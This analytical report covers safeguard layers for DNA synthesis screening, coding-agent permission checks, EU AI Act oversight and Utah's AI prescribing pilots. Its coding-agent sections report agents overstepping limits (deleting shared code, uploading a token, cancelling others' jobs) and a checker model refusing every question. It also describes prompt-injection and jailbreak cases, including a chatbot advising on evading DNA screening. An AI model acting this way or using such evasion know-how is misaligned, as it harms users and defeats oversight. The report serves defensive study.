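The largest gap is that privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals aren't covered. They do an estimated 25% of US research on human pathogens. A supplier that serves only such customers has little reason to pay for screening. Two bipartisan bills in Congress would extend the duty, and the industry mostly supports legislation. In June, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and leaders of American DNA manufacturers signed an open letter supporting mandatory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

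*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese report on the policy, quotes specialists who raise other doubts. Kevin Esvelt of MIT worries about short pieces bought from several suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins notes that the rules for benchtop machines apply only to new ones. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange the many machines already in use, but doesn't require it. Drew Endy of Stanford calls the move to verified screening real progress, but isn't sure NIST will get the money to do its part.

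*UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (The Star, 2026) reported in August that British ministers were considering a legal duty to screen. The EU's bill has the widest coverage of the three, but it is part of a much larger law. In June, EU ministers were divided over that law's extension of drug monopolies (Euronews, *Drug monopoly extension splits EU ministers in Biotech Act debate*, 2026), and such a dispute could delay the screening rules too.

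### Where AI could weaken both layers

A DNA supplier's checks are likely to miss different cases from a chatbot's classifier. An attacker can disguise a conversation to get past the classifier, but the supplier's software judges the DNA sequence, which stays the same however the attacker worded the request to the chatbot. The two systems also belong to different companies and rely on different data. However, nobody seems to have measured how much their failures overlap, and AI gives them some weaknesses in common.

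One risk arises from specialised design tools. The Frontier Model Forum notes that refusal training and request monitoring for these tools have so far existed only in theory. Someone able to use an open design tool can avoid a chatbot's classifier, and the supplier's software may find the resulting sequence harder to recognise. This takes more skill than asking a chatbot, so trained biologists pose a greater risk here than the novices whom chatbot safeguards mainly address.

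A chatbot can also advise users on how to evade the screening. SecureBio tested an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra without classifiers and found that it rarely refused to do this. If a jailbreak yields both biological help and advice on getting past the supplier, the supplier's check is no longer independent of the chatbot's safeguards, so blocking the evasion advice protects both layers.

The layers might miss the same threats even if an attacker makes no effort to evade them. If a developer writes its chatbot rules from the same official lists of pathogens and toxins that suppliers use for their databases, both layers could miss a pathogen or toxin that isn't on the lists.

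AI developers can also help suppliers. Google DeepMind has built a proof of concept called SynthID Bio, which NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes as a watermark for AI-generated proteins that doesn't impair their function. A supplier that detected the mark would know to look more closely, even if the order matched nothing in the database. A missing mark would prove little, because an attacker could choose a tool that doesn't add one.

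### Barriers beyond the DNA supplier

Some attackers will not need synthetic DNA. Gronvall points out that scientists can alter existing DNA in many ways without making it from scratch, and that a scientist may already have a dangerous pathogen in the freezer. The Frontier Model Forum lists further barriers outside the AI system. Sellers of specialised equipment can verify their customers, and high-containment laboratories can vet their staff. Governments can control exports and require audits of "cloud labs", where customers run experiments remotely on automated equipment.

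Identity checks and staff vetting have the same weaknesses here as in verified access to AI models. In cloud labs, experiments may again go unreviewed, because nobody on site might ask what an experiment is for unless the operator assigns someone to do so.

Gronvall also wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparations. Unlike screening, these don't depend on recognising the attacker or the sequence beforehand, and they also help against natural epidemics.

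## Human approval and automatic checks in coding agents

Programmers who use a coding agent have less time to review a request than a reviewer at a DNA supplier, who can telephone a customer before an order ships. They must decide in seconds, sometimes hundreds of times a day, whether to let a command run on their own computers. In August 2026 Anthropic made an automatic check the default in Claude Code, its coding agent, after a test in which people approved most of the dangerous commands they saw.

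### How outsiders can take over an agent

A coding agent works in a loop. The user states a goal, such as "fix the failing test". The model answers with a tool call, which is a request to read or edit a file, fetch a web page or run a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system). A program carries out the call and sends the output back to the model, which chooses its next step. Unless restricted, the commands run with the user's permissions, so the agent can delete or upload whatever the user could.

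The output reaches the model as text, just like the user's instructions. In prompt injection, somebody plants instructions in a file, web page or e-mail that the agent will read, so that the model follows them instead of the user's. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send only the totals to an outside auditor. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice data into a report, which it then asks permission to send to the auditor. The recipient and file name look fine, and the request is wrong only because of the data the agent put in the file several steps earlier.

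Safeguards against prompt injection, in which an attacker misuses somebody else's agent, also have to stop harm that nobody intended. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes agents at the company that deleted shared copies of code after misreading an instruction, or uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster. Many of the published tests cover this kind of overreach rather than attacks.

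### Five layers around a command

| Layer | What it does | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Limits the files and network addresses a command can reach | Some tasks need wider access |
| Fixed rules | Block, allow or ask about particular tools and commands | Nobody foresaw the case, or a rule allows too much |
| Scan of incoming content | Looks for planted instructions and warns the model | The model may follow them anyway |
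| Classifier on each action | Blocks actions that look destructive or unauthorised | It can misjudge what the user agreed to |
| User's approval | Lets a person accept or refuse an action | The person may not read or understand the request |

A sandbox limits the damage a command can do, whether or not anyone recognises the command as dangerous. In Claude Code, the permission mode determines whether the agent asks before an action, and the sandbox determines what the action can reach once it runs, according to Anthropic's *permission modes* documentation. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an Anthropic figure that sandboxing also cut permission prompts by 84%. But users have to configure the sandbox for each new capability, and many tasks need network access, which weakens the isolation.

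Rules that deny an action apply in every mode and, according to Anthropic's *Configure auto mode*, take effect before the classifier. Rules that allow actions are riskier, so auto mode ignores those broad enough to let almost any command through. In the earlier experiment on layered checks, rules and AI judges missed largely different actions, which is a good reason to keep both.

The classifier has the same two-stage design as Anthropic's safeguards against biological weapons, in which a slower stage rechecks whatever a fast one flags. Anthropic instructed the first stage to err towards blocking. Both stages read only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations because they could lead the classifier to a bad decision, and removes tool output because it can contain planted instructions. A web page with such instructions can therefore mislead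 the agent, but it doesn't reach the classifier. However, the classifier also misses useful facts in tool output, such as a listing that shows a job belongs to a colleague.

### Approval fatigue

By default, Claude Code originally asked for approval before every file edit and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. After enough of these prompts, people stop reading them, a problem called approval fatigue.

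Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of Claude's plans. A perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of prompts if 97% of the commands were harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove that users approve prompts out of fatigue. The rejected plans show that users are willing to refuse, but they may be rejecting plans for poor engineering rather than danger.

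Developers' own accounts are stronger evidence. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 users of coding agents, 64% of whom said they often approved at least one kind of action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the figure was still 61%. A command can leak a password without leaving a trace in the code, so careful code review doesn't make up for careless approval. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to check actions less.

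Even an attentive user may learn little from an approval prompt. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

Many people avoid some or all of the permission prompts. By June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule allowing some shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, warn designers against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the approvals may only reflect fatigue. So for many users, auto mode replaces very little human review.

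### Anthropic's test with 1,053 people

To compare people with the classifier, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never actually ran. A tester "caught" the command by not approving it.

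People caught 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). People's catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate did not change.

Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that people approved, and that people stopped 6 that the classifier allowed. The rest of the results follow by subtraction:

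| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person stopped | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. Both missed the other 110, or 10.4% of all commands, compared with 11.0% for the classifier alone. If the testers and the classifier had failed independently, both would have missed 0.864 × 0.110, or 9.5%, and the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116. Chance alone would rarely produce so large a gap, so the commands that the classifier missed were probably harder for people too. The classifier caught 800 of the 910 commands that the testers missed.

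The testers had less to lose than a developer whose own database is at stake, so they may have paid less attention than real users do. They may also have paid more attention because they knew somebody was evaluating them. Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used. It also doesn't say how many harmless commands the classifier blocked in the same sessions, which matters because a classifier could catch every harmful command by blocking everything.

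Anthropic's comparison of real sessions is weaker evidence. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

Anthropic also gains from fewer interruptions. It says auto mode makes its models more practical to leave running for hours, and that business customers who use it submit about 25% more code changes. With that interest in the result, Anthropic chose to compare auto mode with typical users rather than careful ones. In its earlier post, it concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

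### Asking people only about doubtful cases

If fatigue is the problem, people might do better with fewer prompts. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for the first 25 cases and then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further one. In the simulation, 57% of dangerous actions got through when the reviewer saw every action, compared with 42% when the system sent only the riskiest 64% of actions for review. No people took part, and the result follows from the assumed fatigue, but Anthropic's testers did get worse in a similar way.

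In Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond the task, such as reading the user's bank transactions. One group had to approve every action and blocked 59.6% of these overreaching actions. Another group saw only the ten actions that a model had escalated, which included all seven, and blocked 53.9%. The difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that fewer prompts helped. However, the first group spent less than two and a half minutes on its decisions, so fatigue had little time to build up.

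A third group set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the assistant asked, they approved two thirds of the actions that went beyond the task. The "ask" rules didn't help much because they only postponed the decision.

Better information made a bigger difference. Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, with one of four displays:

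| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The user's original instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

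In the invoice example, the last display would show the user that the attachment contains the full invoice data. This display's advantage over the log could be due to chance, but the overall trend is clear. The volunteers were probably more alert than ordinary users because half the requests were unsafe, yet they still approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests with the best display.

It also matters which cases the person sees. As with flagged DNA orders, someone who reviews only blocked commands can't catch the 11% of dangerous commands that the classifier missed, and may also approve some that it blocked. If Anthropic's testers had made the final decision on the 937 blocked commands, they would have approved 800, and 87% of all the dangerous commands would have run, about the same as with no classifier. If reviewers had approved only 24.2% of the blocked commands, the share of dangerous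 commands that ran would still have risen from 11% to about a third.

To catch more overreaching actions, the system would have to ask the user about some actions that it now allows. Anthropic's first published tests suggest which ones. The classifier's first stage missed 6.6% of a set of overreaching actions and flagged 8.5% of ordinary ones. The second stage cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. Suppose Claude Code asked the user about every action that the first stage flagged and the second cleared. If the user stopped three quarters of the dangerous ones, misses would fall to about 9%. With a user as inattentive as the paid testers, they would fall only to about 16%. The user would also get about 40 prompts for every 500 ordinary actions, enough to bring back some of the fatigue.

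### Why miss rates range from 6% to 81%

Published miss rates for auto mode differ so much because the tests used different kinds of dangerous action:

| Test | Dangerous actions | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, invented attempts to leak data | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Anthropic, clearly dangerous commands shown to testers | 1,053 | 11% |
| Anthropic, real overreach in its employees' sessions | 52 | 17% |
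| Ji and colleagues, ambiguous tasks, all actions | 142 | 81% |
| Ji and colleagues, only the actions the classifier checked | 91 | 70% |

The 17% is based on about nine misses, so the true rate for such actions could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a set of code changes hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the shared history. The 0.4% false alarm rate comes from 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees, few of which would have been hard to judge.

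Ji and colleagues tested the April version of auto mode on 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks. A typical request was to cancel "the stale jobs" in a range that included other people's jobs. The right and wrong targets looked alike, so the classifier had to work out what the user was entitled to change. The classifier blocked 32% of the harmless actions it checked.

Part of the 81% comes from actions the classifier never checked. Auto mode allows edits to project files because the user can normally review and reverse them later. In these tasks, some of those files controlled jobs and stored data, so 51 harmful changes went through as ordinary edits. Ji and colleagues say their rate isn't directly comparable to Anthropic's 17%, because Anthropic measured accidental overreach in everyday work.

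In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the same tasks on newer versions of Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code, whose automatic checks missed 54%, 93% and 80% of the out-of-scope actions, respectively. Of the 143 such actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read, so no checker could have reliably enforced it.

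The researchers then added one sentence to each request, such as one saying that the agent could delete only the user's own files in one project. Misses on the same actions fell to 8% for Claude Code, 20% for Qwen Code and between 20% and 26% for Codex, and false alarms also fell. When the agents repeated the tasks with the added sentence, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. But the sentences came from the answer key, and a real user might forget a limit or get it wrong.

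Using a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, as the checker helped less. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1, but only because Opus refused to answer any of the second-stage questions and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On another set of tasks, false alarms rose from 23 to 134 out of 224. Stating the rule also left some problems unsolved. In one run, Codex's checker approved 16 of the 76 actions it had rated as poorly authorised, nearly always on the grounds that the harm would be small or reversible.

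These results qualify Anthropic's comparison between people and the classifier. The testers in that study worked on unfamiliar projects where the dangerous commands were obvious, so it measured how well they paid attention. On an ambiguous task, a real user knows things the classifier doesn't, such as which jobs are theirs. Nobody has yet compared users with the classifier on ambiguous tasks from the users' own work. The user's knowledge is probably most valuable at the start, when one sentence about what the agent may change can settle hundreds of later decisions.

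### Tests against prompt injection

Anthropic also paid Apollo Research, an AI safety company, to test the classifier by inserting invented attacks into records of real coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of the attacks at first. It missed 7% in a second round, after Anthropic gave it more information about its environment, such as whether a code repository was public. Anthropic had never seen some of the second-round attacks, so it could not have tuned the classifier to them.

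Trajectory Labs tried 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. But Anthropic's latest models resisted nearly all of the attacks even with permission checks switched off, when only about one in 1,100 attempts succeeded, so the test reveals little about what auto mode adds. The extra layer made a clearer difference for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Attacks succeeded 19% of the time with full access and 5.8% with Codex's automatic review, a reduction of more than two thirds. Trajectory Labs had developed the attacks against an older Claude model, and attacks designed for the newer ones might succeed more often.

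The software developer Simon Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant approval prompts, but wants more independent confirmation of the results on prompt injection. In a post also called *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) doubts that any classifier could catch malicious behaviour hidden in a software package that an agent seems to have good reason to run. He would rather keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm, which is the principle behind a sandbox.

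Another approach is to test a command before deciding whether to approve it. The system in *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) runs each command in a copy of the workspace, reports the effects to a separate AI approver, and undoes the changes if the approver blocks the command. When the harmful behaviour was hidden inside a tool, harm still occurred in 7.8% of tasks, compared with at least 35.3% for six existing systems. The new system blocked only 1% of harmless versions of the same tasks. Using a copy of the workspace can protect files, but it can't recall data that a command has already sent elsewhere, so the trial run also needs limits on network access.

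### When decisions return to the user

When auto mode blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and usually looks for a safer way to do the task, or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval, or stops if no user is present. The classifier should never approve some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service. To go ahead with one of these, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

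With a false alarm rate of 0.4%, a session would need about 5,000 harmless actions to collect 20 false alarms, so reaching that limit would normally mean something was wrong. On tasks like those of Ji and colleagues, where the rate was 32%, three harmless actions in a row would all be blocked about 3% of the time. Control would then return to the user fairly often on ambiguous work, where the user's knowledge is most useful. But the user may have been away for hours and would need a display of what the agent had done, like those Hossain and colleagues tested. Actions that the classifier wrongly allows do not trigger a return to the user.

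AI companies' own staff see only a small share of what agents do. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that Anthropic's internal monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week and that people read about 50 of them, or one in 2,000. At five minutes each, reading all 100,000 would take more than 200 full-time reviewers. AI agents often do the first review, so another model may have chosen the few transcripts that people read.

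## Rules that require a human check: the EU AI Act and Utah's prescribing pilot

A software company can decide for itself how many of an AI agent's actions a person reads, but in some other areas the law decides how much human review is needed. The European Union's AI Act will require human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk, including many that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a visa. Utah, by contrast, lets AI systems prescribe certain medicines under a doctor's supervision, and its rules set out in advance when the doctor stops approving each prescription.

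### What overseers must be able to do

In the official text, the European Commission's *Article 14*, the first duty falls on the provider, the company that develops the system. It must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The oversight should reduce the risks of normal use and of "reasonably foreseeable misuse". The provider can build the necessary measures into the system or specify them for the deployer, the organisation that uses it. In either case the overseers must be able to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

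1. Understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly.
2. Remain aware of automation bias.
3. Interpret the output correctly.
4. Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output.
5. Interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

A loan officer, for example, would need to know that the system's training data included few self-employed applicants, and would need the power to approve one it has rejected.

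Article 14 of the EU AI Act names automation bias, but it requires only that overseers be able to "remain aware" of it, and people can know about a bias and still have it. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that accurate systems are harder to supervise because people who trust a system are less likely to notice its failures. The essay is wrong to claim that Article 14 doesn't acknowledge such problems, but its claim that the article doesn't address them has some force.

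Awareness is also difficult to inspect. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that traditional compliance tests can't easily address a requirement like this. It is harder to check that a person would press a stop button in time than to check that the button works. A practical test would be to plant known errors in the overseers' normal work, as Anthropic did with dangerous commands.

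The Act adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as using a camera to identify a face in a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Suppose each verifier confirms 30% of false matches. If their errors are independent, both will confirm 9% of false matches. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because both are looking at the same blurred picture, both will confirm 19.5%. The Act's Recital 73, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, allows both verifiers to come from the same organisation and one of them to be the system's operator. The two-person rule doesn't apply to police, migration, border or asylum work where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate, although a false match there can have very serious consequences.

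These duties don't apply yet. The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but amendments that took effect on 27 July postponed them, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The rules will now apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*) and to AI embedded in products from 2 August 2028 (Leaseurope, *New application dates high risk AI system rules*).

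### When a reviewer makes decisions worse

Article 14 relies on a capable person with enough information and authority to catch a system's errors. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines results from 106 experiments that measured how well people and AI performed alone and together. Across 370 effect sizes, the combination did worse on average than the better of the two alone, by a fairly small 0.23 standard deviations (*g* = −0.23).

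Combining people and AI reduced performance on tasks that involved making decisions, and worked better for creating content. The result also depended on whether people or the AI did better alone. In an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and the two together 69%. In another, on classifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. People who were better at the task than the AI seem to have been better at telling when to trust it.

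Some simple arithmetic explains why. Let *a* be the share of cases the AI gets right, *c* the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and *w* the share of its right answers that the reviewer spoils. Then

combined accuracy = *a* + (1 − *a*) × *c* − *a* × *w*

Suppose the AI is right in 90 of 100 cases, and the reviewer corrects four of its ten errors but overturns nine of its 90 right answers. Accuracy falls to 85%. The reviewer improves accuracy only if *c*/*w* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*), where *a* is the AI's accuracy, *c* is the reviewer's chance of correcting a wrong answer, and *w* is the chance of overturning a right one. At 90% accuracy, the reviewer must be more than nine times as likely to overturn a wrong answer as a right one. At 99%, the reviewer must be more than 99 times as likely. A reviewer whose skill stays the same can therefore go from helpful to harmful as the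 AI improves.

But accuracy gives every error equal weight, and a safeguard should give more weight to the more harmful ones. If the reviewer in the example can only block decisions, and a wrong block causes a day's delay while a wrong approval could kill someone, then stopping four dangerous decisions is worth nine delays. Vaccaro and colleagues' result is a strong argument against adding a person to improve average accuracy, but a weaker one against giving a person a veto over rare and serious harms, provided the person uses it.

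Expertise only partly protects people from following wrong AI suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists graded 50 breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, the radiologists graded about 80% of scans correctly, whatever their experience. When it was wrong, the least experienced graded 20% correctly and the most experienced 46%.

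An overseer may also share the system's fault. In a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy made hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI. They were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. Their own biases also affected the outcome. A single rejection rarely looks discriminatory, so somebody who sees one applicant at a time may be unable to notice the pattern. Statistics on all the decisions would reveal it much more reliably.

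Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveys 41 such policies and argues more broadly that people mostly can't do the oversight the policies require, and that requiring it makes matters worse by lending legitimacy to faulty systems. An agency can buy a poor algorithm, assign an official to oversee it, and blame the official when the algorithm goes wrong. Green proposes that agencies first justify using the algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review.

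### Ways to strengthen the check

Defenders of human oversight can reply that many of these experiments gave people poor tools, but the evidence on better interfaces is mixed. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant benefit from showing people the AI's explanations or its confidence. In Hossain and colleagues' study of agent permissions, however, the best display more than halved the share of unsafe requests that volunteers approved. That display probably helped more because it gave reviewers facts they lacked, whereas an AI's explanation is often just its argument for its own answer.

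Doctors trained in the use of AI can still be substantially misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 44 doctors with 20 hours of such training worked through six medical cases. Half received sound advice from a chatbot and scored 84.9%. The other half received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases and scored 73.3%. Because every doctor had taken the training, the trial can't show whether untrained doctors would have done worse.

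Overseers can also lose skills after they qualify. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues compared colonoscopies performed without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced an AI aid. Doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones. Other changes at the centres could explain some of the drop, but a deployer that relies on human backup should probably have its staff regularly work without the system.

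A reviewer can also commit to a judgment before seeing the machine's. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo et al., 2024) found that wrong advice did more damage when people received it before making their own decision. The order seems to matter less when the advice is good. In *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett et al., 2025), a trial with 70 clinicians, those who consulted an AI first scored 85%, those who consulted it second scored 82%, and those without it scored 75%. Judging first protects mainly against bad advice, which is what an overseer is there to catch. But the reviewer has to do the whole job again, which uses up most of the time the AI saved.

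Selective referral concentrates that effort on doubtful cases. The best evidence for it comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with more than 100,000 women, whose final results Gommers and colleagues published in 2026. An AI scored each scan for risk, then one radiologist read most scans and two read the riskiest. This cut the reading workload by 44% compared with having two radiologists read every scan. Cancers found between screenings were no more common, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76 under double reading. But at least one radiologist still read every scan. If nobody checks the cases the AI doesn't refer, the result depends on how often the AI fails to flag a case it gets wrong.

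### Utah's timetable for removing the doctor

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily waive certain state rules so that companies can test AI. Its first prescribing pilot was with Doctronic, whose AI renews existing prescriptions for chronic conditions. In October 2026 the office added Nolla Health, whose AI can issue a first prescription for mild to moderate acne. According to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, patients pay $4.99 for a subscription, answer health questions and upload photos of their faces. The AI recommends a treatment and checks on them weekly. Patients who don't improve move to a human clinician.

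Doctronic's stages come from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), and Nolla's from ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026):

| | Doctronic | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI may do | Renew 192 listed medicines for 30, 60 or 90 days | Start and refill topical acne treatments for adults |
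| Doctor approves each prescription | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Doctor reviews each one afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Second stage, up to about 500 patients |
| Later checks | 5–10% of renewals each month | A weekly sample |

Accounts differ slightly on when Nolla's second stage ends. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, says it ends at the 500th patient, while Nolla's medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, told KSL that it covers roughly the next 500 patients after the first 100.

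In the first stage, the doctor approves prescriptions and can stop a bad one. In the second, the doctor's review can only limit the harm from a bad prescription, because the patient may already be taking the medicine. In the third, the doctor is closer to an auditor who looks for recurring faults.

In an April 2026 letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce refused, saying a doctor was still reviewing every renewal (*DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). That was a fair answer for the first stage, but the plan is to remove that review in later stages. The department says those stages will begin only after the AI has shown consistent safety. Doctronic's plan lists what the company must measure, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no passing threshold.

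Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI's decisions generally matched doctors' decisions during the first five months. The sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, so the state has begun an independent review.

Green wants evidence that human oversight works before an agency relies on it, while Utah asks for evidence that the AI works before reducing oversight. Utah's approach at least treats the reviewer's time as something to justify, and it keeps the company responsible after human review ends. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for physical harm caused by the AI. Federal law may still be an obstacle. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University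 of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can't waive federal rules, and asked whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs federal approval.

### A list that persuasion can't change

Nolla says its AI can only select from treatment pathways approved in advance. The pilot excludes oral medicines. If the software that issues prescriptions enforces a list of approved medicines, a patient who persuades the AI to recommend something else still won't receive it. Unlike a classifier, a fixed list involves no judgment that an attacker could influence.

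Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* (2026) reports that, in a security test, the company Mindgard manipulated Doctronic's public chatbot into tripling the dose of a strong opioid, recommending an illegal stimulant as a treatment and spreading false claims about vaccines. Mindgard's product chief said such systems were among the easiest targets he had ever broken. The researchers said the flaws remained after they alerted Doctronic in January.

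The tests used the public chatbot, not the version in Utah's pilot. Doctronic's co-founder, Matt Pavelle, replied that all its programmes exclude controlled substances, whatever appears in a conversation. If so, the list would have prevented anyone from using these tricks to obtain the opioid through the pilot, even though the model's own training had failed.

This protection depends on which medicines are on the list. Doctronic's list includes blood thinners and diabetes drugs that can cause serious harm if a patient's condition has changed. Its second entry is a headache remedy containing butalbital, a barbiturate that can cause dependence, although the company says in its proposal that it focuses on medicines with low abuse potential. A medicine on the list may also be wrong for a particular patient. That judgment still depends on the conversation, and Axios notes that a malicious user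 could influence the medical summaries the system writes. A doctor who relies on such a summary would then be reviewing information the attacker had manipulated.

Nolla's much shorter list limits the number and severity of possible mistakes. Skin creams can cause irritation and some are unsuitable in pregnancy, but a wrong one is far less likely to kill a patient than a wrong blood thinner. This makes acne a sensible condition for trying a first prescription without a doctor.

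### What a clean record proves

Suppose the doctor finds no errors in the first 100 cases. If the AI's true error rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of this is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰, which is still about 5% when *p* is 3%. At the usual 95% confidence level, 100 clean cases are therefore compatible with any error rate up to about 3%. For *n* clean cases, the limit is roughly 3/*n*.

This assumes that the doctor notices every error. If the doctor notices only half of them, the limit doubles:

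| Cases without a detected error | Highest plausible error rate | The same, if the doctor notices half the errors |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 5.9% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 0.48% |

Automation bias thus weakens both the doctor's check and the evidence for removing the doctor. If reviewers accept whatever the AI suggests, even a poor system will have a perfect record, and a doctor may tire of routine acne cases much as programmers tire of permission prompts. Nolla could reduce this problem cheaply by having the doctor choose a treatment for each of the first 100 patients before seeing the AI's choice.

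A perfect record is unlikely. Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its AI's recommendations in earlier cases. If they disagreed with 4%, they would agree on 100 cases in a row less than 2% of the time. Two good dermatologists may also prefer different creams, so the state has to decide which disagreements count as errors. If four of the first 100 recommendations count as errors, the true error rate could plausibly be from about 1% to 10%.

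An error rate of 0.6% would mean 60 wrong prescriptions among 10,000 patients, and the final stage would find them slowly. Suppose Doctronic's AI renews 1,000 prescriptions a month and gets six wrong. A doctor who checks 5% of the renewals has about a 26% chance of seeing at least one of the six. Over a year that chance rises to 97%, but by then the AI would have made 72 errors.

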